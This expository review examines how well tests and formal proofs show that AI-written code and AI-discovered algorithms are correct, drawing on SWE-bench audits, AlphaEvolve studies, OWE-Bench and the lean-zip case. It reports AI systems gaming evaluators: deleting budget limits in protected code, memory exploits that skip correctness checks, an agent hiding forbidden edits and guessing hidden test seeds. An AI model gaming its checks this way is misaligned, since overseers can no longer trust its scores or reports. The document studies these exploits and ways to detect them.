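A fast program can quickly run as many tests as the rule requires. A sorting routine that takes a millionth of a second could run three billion tests in under an hour, not counting the time to check the answers. If none failed, its failure rate would be put below one in a billion calls. Software that controls a machine is much harder to test, because its safety requirements usually limit failures per hour. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or 340,000 years.

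Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also asked whether programmers could save time by fixing each fault they found and extrapolating from the improvement. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over the first six repairs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

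The exceptions are programs that people use rarely but can test quickly. If a program receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same requirement would take about 16 months. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming for most critical software is "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, strongly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

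### Where the arithmetic stops working

The limit of 3/*n* applies only if the tests are drawn from the conditions the program will meet in use. Suppose a payment program passes 3,000 tests, all in dollars, but gets every yen payment wrong because yen have no cents. If 2% of its real payments are in yen, its failure rate in use is 2%, twenty times the 0.1% limit calculated from the tests. More tests in dollars would lower the calculated limit without changing the real failure rate.

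For the limit to hold, the tester must also choose the program before running the tests. A program that fails on 0.3% of inputs has about one chance in 8,000 of passing 3,000 random tests, so the tests will almost certainly catch a single program this bad. But if a discovery loop tries 10,000 programs of this quality on the same tests, about one will pass by luck, and the loop will pick it. This can happen even when nothing exploits the tests. The tester can restore the limit by running the chosen program on 3,000 new inputs.

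Ordinary software rarely meets either condition. Developers usually write tests for the cases they think of, and a coding agent may revise its work until those tests pass. Measuring how well these tests predict correct behaviour therefore requires checking the passing code in some other way.

### Early measurements

The first large measurements concerned programs that repaired other programs. GenProg, a genetic-programming system that predates language models, altered faulty software until it passed a set of tests. In 2015 Qi and colleagues reran its published repairs. They found that some did not really pass the tests and others passed but damaged the software, according to *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Some of the tests checked only for a rough sign of success, not for the correct output. When GenProg repaired the interpreter for the PHP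 language, the test setup used the altered interpreter to help judge its own results.

Later repair systems had the same problem. Researchers collected 1,988 changes made by a system called PraPR that passed all the tests, and labelled only 83 of them correct. These systems tried many small edits more or less blindly, so most of the changes that passed did so by accident. Modern language models start from a much better guess, so the PraPR figures are of little use for predicting how often their code is correct when it passes the tests.

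EvalPlus, released in 2023, tested language models on short, self-contained programming problems. It added 80 times more tests to existing benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems), using a reference program to supply the right answers. The new tests exposed wrong programs that had passed the original ones. A reference program is easy to write for a ten-line function, but a change to a large project may affect files, databases and other programs, so its correct behaviour is much harder to specify.

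### Changes to real projects

Most of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real problem reports in open-source software. A coding agent receives a report and the project's code, and succeeds if its change passes the tests the developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people have checked.

UTBoost used a language model to write more tests for SWE-bench and found 345 incorrect code changes that the benchmark had accepted. The benchmark's software for reading test logs had also misread them, and fixing it changed dozens of results even without the new tests.

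Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched harder for gaps in the tests. Their system first writes tests for any code near the change that the existing tests don't run. Then, in a form of mutation testing, it writes plausible but wrong versions of the developers' fix and adds tests to catch any that still pass. One task involved passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but the original test used a password that was already text. As a result, 25 changes without the conversion passed the test, although they would fail if someone had set the password as a number.

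Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 changes that had passed the original tests, all written by the 30 best agents on the benchmark's public ranking. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the changes, or about 20%. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In a sample of 100 rejected changes, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

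Some of the new tests were faulty too. Yu and colleagues read through all 500 tasks and found 53 with added tests that required some incidental detail of the developers' fix. They corrected these tests before calculating the 20%. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests reject 1,683 changes, or about 15%.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, examined newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6. An AI agent read each change that had passed, looked for requirements in the task description that the change might violate, and wrote tests for them. A test counted only if the reference solution passed it and a second agent agreed that the description required the behaviour. Of 4,487 attempts that had passed, 1,545 (34%) failed at least one of these new tests.

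The share varied widely between benchmarks. The last column below is calculated from Yao and colleagues' counts, with an attempt classed as wrong if it failed either the original tests or the audit.

| Benchmark | Attempts that passed the original tests | Passing attempts that were wrong | Wrong attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.5% | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 64.7% | 18.2% | 25% |
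| SWE-bench Pro | 51.4% | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 45.7% | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 35.4% | 53.6% | 23% |

The third column suggests that SWE-Marathon's tests are seven times worse than those of SWE-bench Verified. The fourth suggests that they are about equally good, and that each set of tests lets through roughly a quarter of wrong attempts. What differs is how many attempts were wrong to begin with. If a share *g* of attempts is right, and the tests accept all of these and a share *a* of the wrong ones, then the share of passing attempts that are wrong is

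$$\frac{(1-g)\,a}{g+(1-g)\,a}$$

If *a* is one quarter, 8% of passing attempts are wrong when three quarters of all attempts are right, but 43% are wrong when only one quarter are right. A pass is therefore much weaker evidence that the code is correct on a task that the agent usually gets wrong. A team that uses an agent's record on routine repairs to predict its performance on hard new features could badly underestimate how many faults get through.

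These figures depend on the audit's accuracy. A language model wrote the tests and another instance judged them, so the audit probably missed some faults and may have rejected some sound changes. When Yao and colleagues ran the SWE-ABS method on three of these benchmarks, it rejected 248 attempts, but their own audit confirmed only half of those rejections. DeepSWE also supplied almost two thirds of the passing attempts, so the overall 34% mostly reflects that benchmark.

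Reviewers often cannot tell whether a change that passes the tests is wrong. A study called PatchDiff, which Wu and colleagues include in their review, compared 877 passing changes with the developers' own fixes and found that 260 behaved differently on some input. Reviewers examined 77 of the 260 and judged 22 wrong and four right. They could not decide about the other 51, usually because the problem report did not specify what the software should do. More tests would not help with these cases until someone decides that.

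### Tests that the agent writes

A coding agent often has no tests for a new problem and writes its own. Wu and colleagues describe another experiment, which tested how reliable these tests are, using 449 tasks and two models that are now old. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 first attempts passed the AI-written tests, but 50 of these (22%) failed the benchmark's withheld tests. With GPT-4o, 176 passed the AI-written tests and 58 of these (33%) failed the withheld ones.

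The system then revised its code in response to the AI-written tests. More attempts passed, but the share that failed the withheld tests rose to 25% and 36%. If a model misunderstands a request, it is likely to make the same mistake in the code and in the tests, and revising one to match the other doesn't correct it. Newer models probably misunderstand fewer requests, but when they do, a test based on the same misreading still wouldn't catch the error.

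### What maintainers would accept

Another way to check code that passes its tests is to have the project's maintainers review it. In a study published in March 2026, METR asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 changes that AI systems had written for SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The reviewers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

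The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those human changes, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore treated 68% as a full score, so a model whose changes were accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points higher on the automatic tests than with the maintainers. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

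Maintainers could reject a change because it failed to solve the problem, broke other code, or was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two are failures of behaviour, so the rejections do not mean that half of the changes gave wrong answers. The third reason matters to people who maintain the code, and it supports the view that somebody should read the code, but a company that only needs the program to run might accept many of the changes rejected for that reason.

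METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what AI systems can do. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its work after review, as human developers normally do. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The review was also somewhat artificial, since the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they had to ignore missing tests, which favoured the AI systems. The human fixes in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and METR says later ones might do better.

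### Tests that reject correct code

Tests can also fail a program that works. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that the company had earlier recommended. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher investigated these and found 200 broken tasks. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each one separately, and their review found 249. OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

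Some tests required details that the task never mentioned. A task might ask for an error message when a file is missing, while the test accepts only one wording. Some task descriptions left out whole requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Tests that checked too little were less common. The engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

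The best pass rate on this benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Weak tests could explain many of these passes. In other cases, the model may have guessed a detail it was never given, or may have seen the developers' fix during training. A high score on such tasks is weak evidence that the model would do what a new user asked.

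Correct code sometimes fails because of a fault in the system that runs the tests. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) measured this using fixes that exactly matched the developers' own, which language models often produce and which should pass. In one large archive of results, among bugs for which both models had produced such copies, 33.5% of GPT-4's copies were recorded as failures, compared with only 2.5% of those from a model called RepairLLaMA. Comparing the two models by their recorded passes would therefore have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage unrelated to its code.

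When a test rejects good code, a company loses time or the agent rewrites something that already worked, but when a test accepts bad code, the fault reaches users. Stricter tests accept less bad code but tend to reject more good code, as the 53 faulty tasks in SWE-ABS show. Readers therefore need to know how many of the newly rejected changes were correct, as well as the total.

### Discovered algorithms on new data

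All of the measurements so far concern repairs and changes to software. Far fewer published studies compare how algorithms from discovery loops score during the search with how they perform on new data. One of the most detailed comparisons is in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), for which Google DeepMind researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes. A probe is a small program that reads a language model's internal activity and, in this case, raises an alarm if a user seems to be asking for help with a cyberattack.

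AlphaEvolve started from a standard probe design and tried about 2,500 others. On test data that the search had not used, its final program reduced the weighted error from 3.53% to 2.53%, closing about half of the gap between the standard design and the best that seemed possible. The gain was smaller than expected from the scores during the search. Kramár and colleagues attribute this partly to chance. Training a probe involves random starting values, some of which happen to do well on a particular set of examples, and the search kept designs that had benefited from this luck. Scoring each design with several starting values reduced the problem.

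The averages also hide large changes in particular kinds of error. The standard design missed 88% of attacks buried in very long prompts, while AlphaEvolve's final program missed 5%. But the score used in the search left out jailbreaks (requests disguised to get past safeguards) and false alarms on long harmless prompts. On a collection of known jailbreaks, the standard design missed 2.4%, a program from early in the search missed 42%, and the final program missed 11%. These false alarms rose from none to 1.7%. The final program did better than the standard design on another set of disguised attacks, so performance did not fall on everything outside the score. But anyone who looked only at the overall error would not have seen the fourfold increase in undetected jailbreaks, which could matter greatly in a system meant to stop attackers.

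A discovered algorithm can also perform well in new conditions. In *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026) used a discovery loop to design a radio receiver that works without the known reference signals transmitters normally send with the data. The search simulated one standard radio environment. The researchers then tested the receiver in two others, one with a direct line of sight between transmitter and receiver, and report that it performs about as well as the best receivers based on neural networks. But both new environments were also simulated and had the same user speeds as the first, up to three metres per second, so the tests did not cover faster users, such as train passengers.

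### The C compiler

The C compiler that Anthropic's coding agents wrote compiled Linux, a very demanding test because Linux contains millions of lines of code written without this compiler in mind. This result does not refute de Moura's charge that the compiler contains hard-coded values.

A compiler could translate most programs properly and still return stored answers in the few places where its developers' tests were hard to pass. Compiling Linux makes it very unlikely that the whole compiler is a table of stored answers, but it does not rule out a few of them. A compiler can also produce wrong instructions without reporting an error, so someone has to run and use the compiled system to check the result. If the agents kept working on the compiler until it could handle Linux, then Linux was one of their tests too, and compiling a different operating system would be better evidence.

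De Moura's charge would be fairly easy to check. A tester could change the numbers and names in each program in the compiler's test suite, keep the structure the same, and get the new correct answers from an established compiler. A compiler that relies on stored values would pass the originals and fail the altered versions, while one that translates properly should do about as well on both. The tester could also generate thousands of random C programs and compare the two compilers' results, which would measure how much such shortcuts matter overall. It would be best for someone else to run these tests, since neither de Moura nor Anthropic is neutral.

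### Comparing scores with failures in use

Benchmarks can show that tests miss faults, but not how many of those faults would cause problems in use. The missing conversion in the password example matters only if somebody uses a number as a password. To find out, researchers would need to compare code's test results with records of how it behaved after release.

A large software company could measure how well test results predict later faults. For each change, it would record who or what wrote it, which tests it passed, and how it scored on further tests that the author never saw. Six months later, it would count the faults traced to that change and record how serious they were. If changes with perfect scores caused nearly as many faults as those with mediocre ones, the scores would be a poor basis for deciding what to release. The same records would show whether passing tests predicts correct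 behaviour as well for an agent's code as for a person's.

If 2% of one group of changes caused a fault in use and 3% of another did, the company would need about 3,800 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers also tend to test risky changes more, which could make heavily tested code look worse than it is. Assigning the extra tests at random would remove this bias.

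Test results for discovered algorithms are easier to compare with performance in use when the goal is a measurable quantity. Google's scheduling rule saved about as much capacity in its data centres as the simulator had predicted, according to Novikov and colleagues. This is only one success, and Google chose which results to publish. A list of every algorithm a company put into use, with its score during the search, its score on new data and its measured effect a year later, would show how often such predictions hold.

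## How often the search exploits its own tests

A discovery loop is much more likely than a single programmer to find a gap in its tests, and it then builds on what it finds. An evaluator that is good enough for code someone wrote once may therefore be too weak for code it selected.

### How selection favours a rare exploit

Suppose one candidate in 10,000 would exploit a gap in the evaluator. A programmer who submits a single program runs a risk of 0.01%. If a search tries 100,000 candidates, the chance that at least one of them exploits the gap is

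$$1-(1-0.0001)^{100{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-10}\approx 0.99995$$

Exploits often outscore legitimate solutions because the difficulty of the task no longer limits their score. The search then uses them as parents, and their descendants inherit the exploit. To keep the chance of any exploit below 1% in a search this long, fewer than one candidate in ten million would have to exploit a gap in the evaluator. In a search ten times as long, the limit would be one in a hundred million.

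The calculation treats candidates as independent, although each is an altered copy of an earlier one. In practice, a search may never find a gap in its tests that takes an unusual idea to exploit, or it may find a gap early and fill its database with copies of the candidate that exploits it.

Luck can also inflate a winner's score, as it did for the probes that Google designed with AlphaEvolve. Testing on new inputs exposes a lucky program because its score drops, but it may not expose an exploit, which uses a fault in the scoring itself. A search could exploit a flawed proof checker in the same way.

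### From aircraft simulators to GPU code

Researchers in evolutionary computation knew about this problem long before language models could write programs. In 2018 Joel Lehman and colleagues collected dozens of examples in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, a search evolved controllers to brake landing aircraft gently. Some applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's number format and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score.

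GenProg, an early program-repair system, was given a faulty sorting program whose tests checked only that the output was in order. Its fix made the program always return an empty list. On another task, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg deleted the file. These anecdotes show that searches find such gaps, but not how often.

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write code for Nvidia's graphics chips. Sakana claimed that this code ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. Within days, outside programmers reran some of the results, and one found a threefold slowdown. Another suspected that a program was picking up the reference program's answer from reused memory. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation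 code, which let some programs avoid the correctness check.

### How recent exploits worked

In their study of 67 mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was that some conditions have to hold everywhere in a continuous range, while the evaluator tested only separate points. For example, suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

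$$f(x)=1-3\sin^2(10\pi x)$$

equals 1 at every one of those points but falls to −2 halfway between them. If the score rewards a low average, this function beats every honest one. Its average is −0.5, and a function that is never negative can't average less than zero.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* calls reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments but gives no rate. One mathematician in the study described a program that created its own type of list and redefined the list's length. An evaluator that counts spheres by the length of a list would then accept any number the program set.

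A third case involves the cache in which a language model stores intermediate results for each piece of a text it reads. For a long text, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a discovery loop that wrote rules for which entries to discard. A rule had to rank the entries and keep only the best, up to a fixed budget. One edit deleted the few characters of code that applied the budget, so the rule kept everything. The language model then answered the test questions as well as it would have without compression, and the rule got a very high score.

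The same thing happened in a run of 1,500 steps. At step 1,073 the search had found a sound rule that scored about 91. At step 1,264 an edit removed the limit from a part of the program that comments marked as not to be changed. The score rose to about 96, so the search kept the exploit and lost the sound rule. Poudel and colleagues had assumed that OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, would enforce these markings, but it didn't, and its standard prompt didn't mention them to the language model. A fairly small model produced the exploit just by deleting a few characters, perhaps by accident.

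A search can also rewrite a coding agent's harness, the code around the language model that supplies its instructions, tools and checks. In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) evolved harnesses to produce code that both works and resists attack. They classed one artifact, which scored 100/100/100, as reward hacking. In their view, it shows that a search can exploit any acceptance rule based only on the tasks used for the search. In another of their experiments, the agent wrote working, secure code for 35% of new tasks when it used the harness that did best on the search tasks, compared with 43.3% when it used the original harness. That drop may have been ordinary overfitting.

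### An audit of five scorers

The most useful rates for discovery loops come from *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026). They used the logs of 600 searches, covering five tasks and three search methods, to check whether the best program from each search had really done its job. They reran the program when the logs didn't settle this.

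| Task | What the scorer accepted | Searches whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Broadcasting data between clouds | A plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 |
| Broadcasting data between clouds | A plan that understated its own price | 2 of 113 |
| Serving a language model | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
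| Packing circles in a square | No faulty programs | 0 of 120 |
| Placing points to avoid small triangles | No faulty programs | 0 of 120 |

Only 2.5% of the scheduling searches ended with an exploit, but people usually report the best result from many searches. One method's best schedule was an exploit that scored about five times as high as the best schedule the language model produced without evolution. When that exploit was excluded, the method's advantage fell to 2%. In the worst search, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and over a third of all candidates scored at that level.

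A fivefold gain would make many engineers suspicious, but the plans that understated their price were harder to notice. Although their data did arrive, the scorer calculated the price from figures the program had submitted instead of from the real network. One of these plans raised its method's advantage from 5% to 8%, which looks like an ordinary improvement.

### Closing the gaps

Exact arithmetic can remove some gaps completely. Two circles with centres $(x_1,y_1)$ and $(x_2,y_2)$ and radii $r_1$ and $r_2$ don't overlap if

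$$(x_1-x_2)^2+(y_1-y_2)^2\ \ge\ (r_1+r_2)^2$$

An evaluator that uses rounded decimals has to allow a small error, and a search can use that allowance to make every circle slightly too large. If programs must give their answers as fractions, the evaluator can do its comparisons exactly and allow no error.

To check a condition on a continuous range, the evaluator needs a limit on how steep the function can be as well as its exact values at the tested points, because the function might violate the condition between them. If its slope never exceeds *L* and the points are a distance *h* apart, the function can fall by at most *Lh*/2 from the nearest tested point to any untested point. A value of at least *Lh*/2 at every tested point therefore ensures that the function never drops below zero between them. In the example above, *L* is about 94 and *h* is 0.1, so the function would need values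 of at least 4.7 and its value of 1 would fail. Someone has to establish *L* independently, since a program could also misreport its own slope.

Other gaps call for output invariants, conditions that every acceptable answer must meet whatever its score. Poudel and colleagues now require a rule of the simplest type to return exactly the number of entries in its budget, with no repeats. Their evaluator rejects any rule that breaks this condition, however well it scores. The audit by Oved and colleagues suggests that such checks work. In the circle and triangle tasks, the evaluators validated the answers themselves, and none of the 240 searches ended with an exploit.

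An evaluator should also calculate everything it can from its own data. Running the cloud plans again reproduced the false prices, and only a comparison with the real network exposed them. Similarly, an evaluator that first copies a program's answer into a plain list of numbers can measure its length without relying on the program's code. The weakness of invariants is that someone has to think of each one, and people often do so only after an exploit that it would have caught.

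The evaluator's code also needs protection. Poudel and colleagues propose a change of about ten lines that would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the permitted area. *Harmony Harness* lets the search rewrite the harness's built-in tests. Because the easiest way to get past a failing test is to delete it, it also checks that every test in the parent still exists in the child.

Withheld tests catch programs that store the expected answers, but they don't catch a fault in the scorer if it also scores the withheld inputs. The cache rule that kept everything scored 95.6 on questions withheld for a second stage of testing, because keeping everything works on any question.

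### A second model as inspector

A language model can check programs for exploits that nobody wrote a rule against. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had coding agents write programs that pack 26 circles into a 1-by-1 square and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. After each program was scored, a second agent read the code and rejected the program if it seemed to exploit the evaluator.

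When GPT-5.2-Codex wrote the programs, the inspector rejected 7.8% of them in one set-up and 16.6% in another, where the agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It rejected none of the roughly 376 programs written by the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Each figure comes from only two runs, and later programs in a run descend from earlier ones, so a single early exploit could account for many rejections. The inspector was also GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, and the experiment doesn't show how many exploits it missed or how many honest programs it rejected.

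In one of Ishibashi and colleagues' four comparisons, the best valid packing was the same with and without inspection, and in the other three it was worse with inspection. These results don't support their conclusion that inspection helped the stronger model. Inspection used part of a fixed budget, which left less for the search.

A much cheaper check would have stopped the worst exploits. Without inspection, some programs received scores above ten billion, while the best honest packings score about 2.636. Circles that fit inside a square of area 1 have a total area of at most 1, which limits the sum of their radii:

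$$\pi\sum r_i^2\le 1\quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum r_i\le\sqrt{26/\pi}\approx 2.88$$

One line of code could reject every score above 2.88, but it would miss an exploit that produced a score of 2.64. An inspector would be more useful in that case.

The circle-packing searches that Oved and colleagues audited produced no winning exploits. The two experiments used different models, and the coding agents in the inspection experiment could read and change files while they worked. Even so, the comparison suggests that the exploit rate depends heavily on the evaluator and on what the AI writing the algorithm can access, and that no single rate applies to a problem or a model.

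Inspectors can also be exploited. Georgiev and colleagues list unreliable answers from cheap language models among the faults that AlphaEvolve exploited. A search that receives an inspector's decisions thousands of times may begin to produce exploits that look legitimate. Using the inspector only on finalists would avoid this.

### Human audits

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, reports that an AI critic looked for known types of exploit before each experiment. The critic caught many, but new ones still commonly appeared during the search. One participant said that often when a run seemed to be going well, "it was cheating". The mathematicians learned to start with a short run, look at pictures of the results, fix the evaluator and start again. Some asked for a second score that counted violations, so that they could find the best answer with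 none.

This approach relies on a person recognising a wrong answer, and nobody can tell from a picture that a cloud plan has the wrong prices.

Auditing every candidate would take too long and isn't necessary. Oved and colleagues went through each search in order and reran a program only if it would have beaten the best valid program so far. That took about six reruns per search instead of 200. They also point out that if the evaluator had recorded how much of the task each program completed, the records would have shown which programs skipped most of it, without any reruns.

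### Rates among current coding agents

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) gives the broadest recent count of such exploits, though it covers coding agents, not discovery loops. Fourteen models each made eight attempts at 26 engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft, with between 4 and 18 hours per attempt. The agents could test their work on some example cases but could not see or query the cases that decided the score.

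AI reviewers read all 2,912 attempts, and people checked each suspected exploit by hand. They counted an exploit only if it appeared in the agent's commands, whether or not it worked. They found 38, or 1.3% of attempts. Ten were less clear-cut cases in which an agent reused the examples it had been given. Without them, the rate is 1.0%.

Few of these exploits succeeded. One agent edited the software that collected its changes, to hide edits it was not allowed to make, and then reversed the change to that software. Another tried to work out the hidden test cases by guessing the random seeds used to generate them. No attempt to tamper with the grading raised a score, because the grader ran separately, offline, with its own clean copy of the checking code. In seven attempts, an agent wrote special shortcuts for the functions in the public tests, and all seven failed the hidden checks. To look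 for weaknesses before releasing the benchmark, its makers had also told agents to get high scores without doing the work, and sometimes showed them the grader's source code.

Only eight of the 38 exploits earned any reward. They made up 0.27% of all attempts, so a search through 1,000 such attempts would have a 94% chance of including at least one rewarded exploit. But six of the eight came from copying examples and scored no more than 21 points out of 100, while the best model averaged 54.6. A search that kept the highest score would soon have dropped those six. An evaluator can therefore be safe to search against even if exploits are fairly common, as long as none scores higher than the best legitimate solution. The scheduling exploit was much rarer than many of the faults in ordinary code, but it did harm because it scored highest.

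Exploits also affected scores much less than overfitting did in this benchmark. Cancelling the eight rewards lowered each model's average by at most 0.13 points, while the average model scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the examples. However, these agents never received a score from the hidden grader, whereas a discovery loop receives one from its evaluator after every candidate, so the agents' low success rate with exploits may not carry over to discovery loops.

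### Whether stronger models exploit less

The evidence is mixed on whether stronger models exploit tests more often. In the circle-packing experiment by Ishibashi and colleagues, only the stronger model produced exploits. In *OWE-Bench*, three of the 14 models account for 30 of the 38 cases. Two of them, Inkling and Beam 1.0, had the lowest scores, but the third, Gemini 4 Argon, ranked eighth and had the highest rate of exploits, at 5.3%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored poorly and had no counted cases. With 208 attempts per model, a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.4%.

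Argon also had by far the largest drop from the example cases to the hidden ones, at 35 points. Cole and colleagues speculate that some models learn to fit visible tests because training rewarded them for passing such tests. If so, a model's exploit rate may depend more on how its developer trained it than on how capable it is.

These counts can't show whether exploits are becoming subtler, because reviewers in an audit count only the exploits they recognise. A fall in the counts could mean that models exploit the tests less often or that their exploits are harder to detect.

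Researchers could test the two explanations by building an evaluator with several known gaps, from an obvious one, such as a missing limit on the number of items, to a subtle one, such as a price taken from the program's own figures. They would then run the same search with models of different strengths and record which gaps the winning programs used and which defences caught the exploits. Exploits would be getting rarer if stronger models used every kind of gap less often, but harder to detect if those models avoided the obvious gaps and used the subtle ones more.

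Planted gaps cover only the kinds of exploit that the researchers thought of, so experts would also need to audit a random sample of winners from ordinary searches, including programs that had passed every automatic check. If the experts found no exploits in 300 independent winners, and had missed none, the true rate would probably be below 1%. A company that put 50 such algorithms into use each year might then expect at most one exploit every two years. That might be acceptable for rules that can only waste some computing capacity, but not for code that controls access to medical records.

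## What a proof leaves unproved

A formal proof covers every input, but only for the properties in its specification and the verified parts of the program. It also depends on a trusted base that may contain errors. A compression library that AI agents wrote in 2026 illustrates all three limits.

### lean-zip

Many programs use the zlib library to compress data without losing any of it. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude rewrite zlib in Lean with very little guidance. De Moura describes the project, called lean-zip, in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. Claude wrote a readable version, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. For data *x* of less than 1 GiB (about a billion bytes) and any compression level *k*,

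$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(x,k))=x$$

De Moura calls the size limit a by-product of the proof, in which Claude needed to bound the number of steps. By June 2026, according to slides from a Lean talk, the theorem instead had a limit that the library's users can set.

This theorem does not guarantee that compression makes files smaller, since two functions that returned their input unchanged would satisfy it. It also applies only to files that lean-zip itself compressed. It does not cover what happens when someone opens a damaged or malicious file that may not have come from any compressor.

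In April 2026 Kiran Gopinathan, who writes about formal verification, had another Claude agent test lean-zip and published the results as *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not give up on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, used tools that detect forbidden memory access, and wrote 48 files modelled on known attacks on zlib. In 105,823,818 executions it found no memory fault in lean-zip's own code, but it found two other problems.

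One bug was in lean-zip's parser for ZIP archives, about which nobody had proved anything. An archive records the size of each file inside it. The parser read this number and requested that much memory without checking it against the archive's real length, so a 156-byte archive with a recorded file size of several billion gigabytes crashed the program. The ordinary unzip program makes this check.

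The more serious problem was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24. It did this sum with 64-bit numbers, which start again from zero after $2^{64}-1$. For the largest possible *n*, the result was

$$24+(2^{64}-1)\equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and allowed the program to write far more than that. Errors of this type can let an attacker take over a program, and this one affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. According to the release notes for Lean 4.29.1 (2026), the runtime now reports an out-of-memory error instead.

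Supporters of proof cite the fact that no faults were found in the verified code, which Gopinathan also considers the more remarkable finding. Sceptics cite the two faults found outside it, because anyone who opens an archive with lean-zip relies on the parser and the runtime as well as the verified functions.

The clean result is weaker evidence for proof than it may seem, because the tools looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's design prevents most memory errors in any Lean program, proved or not. A better test of the theorem's value would be to run the same attack on an unproved Lean version and compare the two versions' answers. The faults don't contradict any theorem, but they are a reason not to call the whole library proved. The slides from June still include the claim that the AI "proved the code correct".

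### Correct programs that run too slowly

Specifications often omit running time. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can matter. Their system gives a language model a programming-contest problem with a Dafny specification, and the model has up to 20 attempts to write a program and a proof that the verifier accepts. It succeeded on 56.4% of 250 problems, compared with 11.6% for GPT-5.5 with a single attempt. Breen and colleagues then translated the verified programs for the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the contest's tests on them.

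| Difficulty | Problems | Verified | Passed the tests | Ran out of time | Ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 75 | 32 | 39 | 4 |
| Medium | 100 | 52 | 6 | 44 | 2 |

None of the recorded failures was a wrong answer, as one would expect if the specifications were right. But only 6 of the 52 verified programs for medium problems would have been accepted in the contest.

A slow program is often easier to prove correct than a fast one. Suppose a program must decide whether any two numbers in a list add up to a given total. A program that tries every pair is obviously correct, but a list of 200,000 numbers has about 20 billion pairs. A faster program sorts the list and starts with the smallest and largest numbers. If their sum is too small, it moves up from the low end, and if the sum is too large, it moves down from the high end. This takes only a few million steps, but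 the proof has to show that the program never skips a pair that works. A system that rewards only accepted proofs therefore tends to produce the slow program.

Another cause Breen and colleagues give is that Dafny's Python versions of sets and maps are slow, so some of the 44 programs may use good algorithms and still run out of time. Running each program on larger and larger inputs would help separate the causes. If doubling the input makes a program take four times as long, the algorithm is probably the cause, while a slow translation would usually multiply every running time by a similar factor.

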